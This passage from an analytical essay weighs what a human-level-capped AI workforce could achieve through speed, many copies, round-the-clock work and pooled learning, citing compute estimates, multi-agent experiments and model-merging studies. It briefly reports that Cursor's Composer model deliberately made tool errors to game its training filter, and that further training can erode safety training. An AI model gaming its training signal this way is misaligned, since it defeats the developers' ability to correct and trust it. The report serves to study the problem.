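Those descriptions suggest human methods applied in very large quantities. Earlier AI results fit the same pattern. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and equalled it in 36. Gómez-Serrano remarked that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, so the gain was mostly speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts managed to understand the argument AI used in October to prove a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

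A person also had a large part in the Riemann proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof seems to have required the expertise of its human guide, unlike other recent AI results. Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude over months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizing Quanta).

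The breadth of the Riemann proof is the best evidence of thinking that no human could do. Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, both the highest figures of the five. The numbers are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, largely by file name. They are consistent with a comment by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who, according to Torres, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador compares the method to Deep Blue's, except that this search was wide as well as deep, and argues that only an AI trained on the literature of every field could search all of them at once.

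The proof is long, but one person could read all of it. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000 pages, then called that number a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge expects to turn out to be unnecessary. At 20 pages a working day, a person could read all 60,000 pages in 12 years, and a reader ten times as fast could do it in about 14 months.

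Mathematicians disagree about what to make of the proof. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on it as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, first compared Alpöge to someone finding a book in a library and taking it off the shelf, but then conceded that this suggested too little agency and admitted being unsure how to judge the achievement. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

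The result also can't be credited to speed alone. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a research version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, though it raised the proven minimum for the share of the function's zeros that obey it. Success came three months later with an expert guide, months of joint work and probably a better model, and nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

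The evidence so far is consistent with human-like steps combined across more fields than one person commands. A composite expert has that breadth from the start, and a fast thinker might acquire it over time. If mastering a field takes five years, mastering twelve takes sixty years, or six years at a speedup of 10. A fast copy that could study, and that forgot less than people do, might start as one first-rate human and become close to a composite without ever learning faster than a human per subjective hour. A cap that allows unlimited study therefore also needs to limit total thinking time to keep the AI within one person's range.

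### What waiting does to a speedup

Mathematics suits a fast thinker because it involves very little waiting. Most projects include experiments, deliveries, or decisions by other people. Let a project take one unit of time at human speed, and let s be the share of it spent waiting for such things. The thinking takes the rest, 1 − s. A speedup of k shortens only the thinking, so the project now takes s + (1 − s)/k, and

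overall gain = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With s = 0.2 and k = 10, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.6 times. The waiting remains however large k becomes, so the speedup can't exceed 1/s, which is 5 here.

| Share spent waiting (s) | Gain at k = 10 | Gain at k = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
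| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A project reaches half of the possible gain at k = (1 − s)/s, which is only 4 when s = 0.2. Bostrom's speedups of 10,000 and more would be almost entirely wasted on such a project. Reducing the waiting would help far more. If the copy running at ten times human speed found a way to halve s to 0.1, the gain would rise to 5.3, which is more than infinite speed could achieve with s at 0.2.

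A fast thinker can reduce s in some ways that the formula, which holds s fixed, leaves out. It can spend a subjective month designing each experiment and so need fewer of them, or replace some with simulations. It can also work on something else while it waits, which raises its total output but doesn't finish the first project any sooner. However, every step that needs a person's approval adds to s.

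Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gave a fuller list of such limits in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei asks how much extra intelligence adds when other things stay the same, just as economists ask how much one more worker adds when land and machinery are fixed. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own speeds. Some questions need data that nobody has, as in particle physics. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits slow things down, often for good reason, and the laws of physics can't be broken. Amodei expects most of these limits to be strict at first and to weaken as AI finds ways around them, for example with laboratory methods that replace animal tests.

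Amodei forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a gain of about 10. By the formula, a gain of 10 requires s to be no more than 0.1 at any speed, and a system with a speedup of 10 would achieve it only if there were no waiting at all. Amodei has in mind millions of copies, each more capable than a Nobel laureate across most fields, which could redesign the experiments. His forecast is therefore little evidence of what one fast copy limited to human ability could do.

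In a contest, the gain from speed depends on being faster than the opponent. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* describes a robot hand that beats people at rock-paper-scissors every time by using a high-speed camera to see their throw as it forms. The robot needs hardly any intelligence. In high-frequency trading, a lead of a nanosecond can win most of the trades. A capped system with a modest speedup could have a large advantage over human opponents wherever the first to respond wins, even if it gained little in a laboratory.

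### How fast models run now

Bostrom's large estimates of AI speed start from hardware, where electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons, as *Superintelligence 5* notes. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objects that a chip's clock speed is almost no guide to how fast an AI thinks. A language model has to finish each token before it starts the next. On the chips of the time, an efficient matrix multiplication took about 100 microseconds and each token needed about 200 of them in sequence, so a model produced a token about every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second. The post concludes that models did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense.

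Speeds have risen since then, at a price. Goedecke, in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, compares the fast modes that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in February 2026:

| Model | Normal speed (tokens a second) | Fast mode | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65 | about 170 | Six times the price |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 65 | over 1,000 | Some ability, since the fast version is a different model |

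Goedecke guesses that Anthropic gets its extra speed by having each chip serve fewer users at once, which wastes capacity and would explain the price. OpenAI uses very large chips made by Cerebras, which can keep far more of a model in fast memory. High speed does not require a weaker model, since Cerebras was already running GLM-4.7, which has about 355 billion parameters, at 1,000 tokens a second.

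These figures are hard to convert into a speedup. One commenter under the clock-speed post equates 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second, which is 20 times as fast as a quick typist but only about 8 times as fast as a person talking. The post itself puts the model not far from human reading speed. These comparisons don't measure the speed of thinking, because people think a good deal that they never put into words, and a model may write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that an expert sees at once.

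The time taken to finish the same task to the same standard is a better measure. Suppose an expert needs eight hours for a task and a model needs 500,000 tokens. At 65 tokens a second, the model takes a little over two hours, a speedup of 3.7. At 170 tokens a second, it takes 49 minutes, a speedup of 9.8. If the project around the task also has s = 0.2, the overall gain rises from 2.4 to 3.5. Paying six times as much therefore gets the project done about one and a half times as fast.

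Even this measure overstates the machines' advantage, because people mostly apply it to tasks that models can already do well. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only by taking far more time than those players did, which contradicts another commenter's claim that AI has been far faster than humans at every task it has managed to do. Goedecke thinks accuracy matters more than raw speed. He says a sixfold increase in speed isn't worth 20% more mistakes, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes rather than waiting for the model.

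## What more copies and longer hours add

When waiting uses up the benefit of extra speed, the developer of a capped system can still run more copies and run them for longer. The human-equivalent workforce combines speed, numbers and hours in one figure:

human-equivalent workforce = copies × speedup × hours worked a week ÷ 40

If 1,000 copies work at ten times human speed for all 168 hours of the week, they do as much work as 42,000 full-time people working 40 hours a week (1,000 × 10 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42,000).

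Longer hours account for a factor of 4.2 in that figure, or closer to 5 after allowing for holidays and sick leave. In some jobs, covering nights and weekends matters more than the extra labour. A hospital that wants someone watching its network for intruders at all hours has to employ about five people to do what a single copy could do.

The formula measures the amount of labour, not what it achieves, and it gives the same score to workforces that are good at different things. For example, 42,000 people working at ordinary speed can hold far more conversations at once than 1,000 copies can, but the copies would finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner. The 42,000 figure still gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the combined staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000 in October 2025, less than a quarter of that number.

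### How many copies could run

Most estimates come from one division:

number of copies = computing power available ÷ computing power one copy needs

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early and influential estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he reasoned that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. At 10^15 operations a second, a common guess for the human brain, running 300 million copies for a year would take about 10^31 operations. The computing power per copy and the size of the training run were both estimates for a system that nobody had built.

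Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate started from computers already in use. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running its models. From this and usage data, Epoch inferred that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step was estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and on that basis OpenAI had about 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain would instead have given about 100,000. All these estimates cover only tasks that AI could already do.

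A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarized an estimate of how many agents the whole industry could run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a leading model. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch's researchers projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips it could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Delays in building data centres could postpone all of this.

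AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, projected fewer but much faster copies, with one leading company running about a million at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. The copies in the scenario are superintelligent, so a cap at human ability would rule them out, but the same arithmetic applies to any model that takes as much compute to run.

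| Estimate | Computing power counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Enough to train the first human-level AI | Several hundred million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | What OpenAI used to run models | 7 million workers |
| AI 2027, 2025 | 6% of one company's total in late 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed, or 210 million workers |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | All AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 33 to 171 million agents, or 140 to 700 million workers |

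The estimates vary partly because they differ in whose computers they include. No developer controls close to all of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The computing capacity needed to run one copy varies just as much, depending on the model and on how much text the copy is processing, because the data stored for that text takes up the same scarce memory that holds the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* therefore calculates capacity separately for inputs of 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 tokens, using the model Kimi K2.6 and a minimum speed of 35 tokens a second for each user.

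Its hardware figures also show that running fewer copies makes each one faster. One current rack of chips has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory and can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the full memory once takes 36 milliseconds. In the simplest design, the machine must do this for every token, so each copy produces at most 28 tokens a second. To reach 35, the operator has to leave about a fifth of the memory empty, and doubling the speed again means removing roughly half the copies. Newer designs avoid some of the reading. Within limits, an operator can therefore run 1,000 fast copies or several thousand slow ones for similar money.

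Li and Bye count only working hours, which amounts to assuming that an AI agent works at human speed, a speedup of 1. An agent generating 35 tokens a second would run at about four times human speed based on Epoch's figure for how fast people think, but at only 0.13 to 1.3 times human speed based on the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks. A speedup of 1 is a sensible middle value, but it could be much too high or much too low.

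Even so, there would be enough computing power to run the 1,000 copies in the example. They amount to 0.003% of the lowest figure for 2027, or perhaps 0.03% after allowing for their speed. The supply is also growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### What a fixed level of ability costs

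*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has depended on models that cost more to run. A developer whose AI is capped would stay at one level of ability and could wait for that level to become cheaper to run.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

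If that rate held, a budget that paid for 1,000 copies this year would pay for 13,000 next year. But the price of a given level of ability falls more slowly as that level gets older, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A developer who stops at a fixed ceiling will therefore see the slower declines most of the time.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much less dramatic fall in 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, roughly halving each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's index is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changes it by 0.49 log points a year.

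Both results can be right. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and a customer who keeps using a more expensive model doesn't pay that price. The operator of a capped workforce could switch whenever a cheaper model reached the same score, so the faster decline is probably closer to what it would pay for thinking. But finished work costs more than thinking. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article noted that open-ended work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the price of all this to fall much more slowly.

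In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with the $50 to $100 a software engineer might be paid. The example workforce works 1.68 million hours a week. At those rates it would cost $1.7 million to $17 million a week, plus the provider's charge for high speed, while people would cost $84 million to $168 million. A large company could easily afford the AI workforce, but a small regulator probably could not.

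### What the thousandth copy adds

If the job is to translate a million separate letters, the thousandth copy adds as much as the first, but it may add almost nothing if all the copies work on one problem.

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, 100 copies trying once each have a 63% chance and 1,000 are almost certain to succeed, so most of the later copies add little. If p is 0.1%, it takes 1,000 copies to reach 63%. If the model can't solve the problem, p is zero and more copies don't help.

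Repeated attempts by the same model are not independent. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model tried repeatedly to fix real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If each attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, 27 attempts would have fixed 99% of the faults. But the model found some faults easy and failed on others almost every time, so the extra attempts mostly repeated earlier failures. Reaching 56% also requires a way to recognize a correct fix, such as the automatic tests used for software. Where no such test existed and the researchers picked answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the gains levelled off after several hundred attempts.

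Copies can also waste effort by duplicating each other's work, even when there is plenty to do. If 1,000 copies each pick one of 1,000 equally useful tasks at random, they will cover only about 632 of them. Copies of one model may do worse than random, because they tend to choose the same task as the most promising.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic set 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. The copies worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 copies were no better than one. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files, so that each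 copy worked on errors in a different part. The copies finished a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000.

Dividing work among more workers also requires more coordination. Among n workers, n(n − 1)/2 pairs might need to talk. That is 45 pairs for a team of ten, 499,500 for 1,000 copies, and about 882 million for 42,000 people. Fast copies therefore have an advantage over a nominally equivalent human workforce, because fewer of them have to agree.

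*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes how coordination problems slowed AI agents at the software company Cursor. The agents at first had equal status and locked the shared files they were working on. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for locks. With nobody in charge, they also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out without consulting each other. Hundreds of agents could then work on one project for weeks. This kind of hierarchy removes most of the 499,500 possible one-to-one conversations among 1,000 agents, but it makes the team depend on how well the planners divide the work.

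### Experiments that compare teams with single agents

Cursor and Carlini were trying to build something, so neither ran a controlled comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organizing a team, in 180 configurations covering four benchmarks and models from three companies. Every arrangement had the same tools and total token budget.

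A team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could look into different matters separately. All four types of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step changes which steps are possible next. Using a team also tended to stop helping once a single agent could succeed on about 45% of attempts. Agents that worked separately and never checked each other's results multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator reviewed their work.

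The shared budget makes these results understate how well large teams can do. Each added agent left the others with fewer tokens, while each of the 1,000 copies in the example has its own computing power. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team without that restriction, in which a lead agent sent several others to search for information in parallel. The team beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test of research tasks, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of a team's advantage may come from using more tokens rather than from working together.

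All of these teams except Cursor's were much smaller than 1,000, and they used models that are now out of date. Better models probably waste less effort on locks and overwritten files, but they can't change the fact that some steps depend on others, which made teams fail at the Minecraft task. The economist Phil Trammell has argued that such limits could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

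### When copies make the same mistakes

Having more copies can also help check a judgment, as when a patient asks several doctors for a diagnosis. This works only to the extent that the doctors make different mistakes.

Let each of n copies estimate some quantity, with an error of variance σ², and let the errors of any two copies have correlation r. The variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

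With m fully independent judgments it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the n copies are worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 copies with r = 0.2, this is 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5. We can think of r as the share of the error variance that comes from a mistake all the copies share, such as a false statement in their training data. Averaging cancels the copies' individual errors but not the shared mistake, so m can never exceed 1/r.

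| Correlation r | Worth of 10 copies | Worth of 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At r = 0.2, the first ten copies supply most of the benefit, and the thousandth adds about 0.00002 of an independent judgment. The formula applies only to copies that answer the same question. If a thousand copies each examine a different program, they still cover a thousand programs, although they may all miss the same type of flaw.

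The value of r for AI systems varies with the question, but experiments suggest that it is well above zero even between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

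*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, even after correcting for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. It also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. This similarity is most extreme when a copy reviews another copy's work.

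Copies have similar ideas as well as similar errors. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each, using settings that encourage variety. The 1,250 answers fell into two main clusters, the larger comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. A thousand people would surely have produced more than two main ideas, though many would have mentioned a river.

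People share errors too, especially when they have had the same teachers, so a committee of 1,000 economists is equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent opinions. The copies are worse off only by the amount their r exceeds the human one. That gap could be large for copies of a single model, because they have all had exactly the same training.

### Copies that need no training

The copies' identical training is a great advantage when work has to be divided. A company hiring its thousandth engineer has to find the person, wait out a notice period and have experienced staff spend months explaining how things are done. Fred Brooks, who managed a large software project at IBM, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later. A new copy starts with all of the model's knowledge. An operator can also duplicate a copy mid-job, so that a hundred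 new ones start with everything it has processed that day, and can shut them down an hour later.

The difficulty of coordinating many workers is a considerably weaker objection when the workers are copies of one AI. Copies use words in the same way and can predict how another copy will read an instruction, so they should need fewer meetings than strangers would. Every member of an organisation made of copies is also as able as the best. And the organisation can grow to 42,000 full-time equivalents for the week in which a dangerous software flaw needs fixing everywhere, which no employer of humans could do. The advantage is largest at the start of a job, because as the work goes on each copy learns things the others don't know unless somebody arranges for them to share.

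However, starting out identical also causes copies to share errors. An operator can reduce r by giving copies different evidence, instructions or tools, and halving r doubles the maximum value that any number of copies can have as judges. Using models from several companies should help more, though evidence from 2025 suggests that this helps less as models improve. Each of these measures also makes coordination harder, because the models have less in common. An operator could reasonably keep the copies identical for dividing up work and use a small, varied group to check it, since at r = 0.2 ten checkers provide more than 70% of the benefit of an unlimited number.

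## Pooling what the copies learn

A human workforce loses much of what its members learn. An engineer who spends years finding out why a certain pump fails can slowly teach colleagues some of it, but the rest is lost when the engineer retires. The operator of an AI workforce can also pool what separate copies have learned by putting it into one model or memory that all of them use.

Suppose the 1,000 copies in the example take 1,000 different jobs. In a year they gather 1,000 job-years of experience, as much as 25 people do in forty-year careers. Much of it will be repetitive, since most office jobs teach some of the same skills. But even if pooling passed on only 1% of the experience, each copy would gain about ten job-years from the others on top of its own.

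### Why digital minds can share more

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has made the best-known argument that machines have a fundamental advantage in sharing what they learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts are connected, and many machines can run the same weights. Brains are wired differently from one another, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head, and people have to teach through words instead. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls education "a slow and painful process" and contrasts it with thousands of identical agents that study different data and then average their weight changes. By 2025 Hinton put the advantage at a factor of millions, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory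 Memorial Lecture*.

TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton* summarizes a version of the argument in which a sentence contains about 100 bits of information. When copies with a trillion connections average their weights, they exchange something like a trillion bits (CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). That equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person almost 1,600 years to say at a rate of one every five seconds without stopping.

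However, the trillion bits measure what the copies send, not what they have learned. Suppose a copy handles ten million tokens in a day, or roughly 500,000 sentences. At 100 bits a sentence, it takes in 50 million bits, so a trillion bits is about 20,000 times more than it could have to report. Hinton's conclusion still holds, because a person would need 29 days of nonstop talking to pass on those 50 million bits.

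In ordinary training, many machines hold identical weights, and each works out a small change from its own share of the data. They average the changes, and all of them adopt the result before the next step. If the shares are equal, this gives the same result as one machine studying all the data. Copies that spent a year in separate jobs, adjusting their weights every night, would no longer be identical, so averaging their changes would not be guaranteed to give that result.

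The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company built on this kind of sharing in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. The firm copies its best engineers and managers as often as it likes, and can copy whole teams that have worked well together. Its central figure is "mega-Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the weights. Patel expects such a firm to preserve every copy's tacit knowledge perfectly, but is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how firms of AIs will work. Whether near-perfect preservation is possible depends on the method used to share what the copies learn.

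| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared written memory | Lessons that copies write down after a job | Notes that every copy can search | Skills that are hard to put into words, and notes that go stale |
| Training on records | Logs of many copies' work, with signs of what succeeded | One updated model | Older skills, and records that customers keep private |
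| Averaging weights | Separately trained versions of one model | One model of the same size | Changes that cancel or dilute each other |
| Distillation | Specialist models, and questions from each field | A generalist that imitates the specialists | Part of each specialist's lead |

### Written memory and training on records

Written memory lets a model learn without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory system made by their own company on 97 simulated bank-service tasks, with four attempts at each. The agent could always search about 700 policy documents, but in the baseline condition it kept nothing between attempts. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent's success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when it could write down lessons but was told only whether it had succeeded. The rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline when the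 agent was also given the correct actions after each failure. Later attempts repeated the same tasks, so part of the second gain came from looking up answers the agent had already been given.

Notes written by one model also helped another. Mistral Large succeeded 22 percentage points more often with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet gained about 7 points from Mistral's. Such notes could help an operator replace a model without losing what it has learned.

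Tests that require applying old lessons to new problems are less encouraging. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

The best system achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement by keeping its whole history in context, with no special memory. Most systems designed to manage memory did worse. One task used an unfamiliar database whose layout changed halfway through. Agents often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback. If copies pooled what they learned, such a belief would spread to all of them and add to the errors they already share.

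*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to the example of 1,000 jobs. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Giving systems feedback after a failure and one chance to revise added a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. These results don't resemble those of an employee who steadily masters a job, though the low scores partly reflect how hard the work is, and stronger models have come out since.

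Notes also lose information over time. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which an AI's memory lost 60% of its facts when the system compressed it to save space.

Training on records changes the model itself. Cursor, the software company, already does this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks for regressions and releases a new version, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but they come from pooling, because every user gets a model that has learned from the others' sessions.

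Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model began to make deliberate tool errors on tasks it was likely to fail. Under this system, a bad habit in one user's copy spreads to the other copies.

The older difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages earlier skills. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes some old data into the new. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one training recipe that used a small amount of replay and kept the damage close to negligible in models of up to 10 billion parameters. It also reports that training on a series of new tasks can weaken a model's safety training, so an operator would have to recheck a capped system's behaviour after every update.

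Researchers have recently tried to prevent forgetting by having a model teach itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a model that could see a worked example to teach the same model without the example. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) applied a related method to programming and found less forgetting than with GRPO, an established form of reinforcement learning. But when Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested this second method in continual training in *Denser ≠ Better*, they found more forgetting than with GRPO, and sometimes total collapse. Both findings may be right, since the programming result covered only one new task. Small errors might do little harm in one round but build up as a model keeps learning from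 itself.

### Merging copies that have grown apart

The operator could instead let each copy train in its own job and combine the weights afterwards. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) averaged the weights of two specialists built from the same 7-billion-parameter model, one for mathematics and one for code. Each specialist solved more than 80% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K test, but the averaged model solved 22%.

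If one of two specialists raised a weight by 3 and the other lowered it by 1, the average change is 1. The mean of the squared changes is 5 and the square of the mean is 1. Lee and colleagues call the difference, 4, interference. It equals the variance of the changes, so it is zero when the specialists make the same change and grows as their changes diverge. In their experiments, a score based on interference grew roughly with the square root of the amount of separate training, so a hundred times as much training would make it about ten times as high. Of 22 merges, 15 did no serious harm and seven produced models far worse than the original.

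Lee and colleagues' repair removes the smaller parts of the averaged change. It brought the GSM8K score back to 81% but did not save most of what the mathematics specialist had learned. On a harder mathematics test, the repaired model scored 30%, compared with 54% for the specialist.

Averaging has another weakness when the jobs are all different. If only one copy in 1,000 changes a certain weight, the average keeps a thousandth of that change. Averaging therefore preserves lessons that every copy learned but almost erases lessons unique to one job, which are the main reason for pooling. Ordinary training avoids this by going back to the data repeatedly. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) combined up to 12 public variants of the same model and found that only the simplest of six methods reliably helped, usually by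 less than 1%.

For this reason, an essay by Pathways AI that calls merging strong seems too optimistic. It suggests giving every user an agent that learns, then repeatedly merging the agents and letting them diverge again. This cycle is more plausible if the merges are frequent enough that the agents don't diverge far in between.

Merging works better when it accounts for how each specialist handles its own kind of input. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded the inputs to each layer of a mathematics model and a code model as they solved problems. They then chose merged weights that reproduced each specialist's output on its own inputs as closely as possible. The merged model averaged 61.1% on seven tests, ahead of the mathematics model (59.8%) and the code model (53.6%). It still lost some of the mathematics model's lead on one hard contest,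 scoring 38.3% against 43.3%.

Distillation trains the generalist to imitate the specialists. The method goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which compressed a group of models into one. In the current version, the generalist writes its own answer to a question, the specialist in that field supplies its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the generalist's probabilities towards the specialist's. The models don't have to stay synchronized. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained on separate data could share knowledge by matching each other's predictions, even when those predictions came from an out-of-date version.

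Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, give the clearest comparison with averaging. They trained six specialists from one model and measured

recovery = (merged model's score − original score) ÷ (specialists' score − original score)

Three ways of merging weights recovered between 24% and 42% of the specialists' gain. The full distillation recipe, which starts from an average of the weights, recovered 97%. The gain was small, since the specialists had raised the average score only from 70.1 to 73.7. But the method is already in commercial use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten specialists into one released model.

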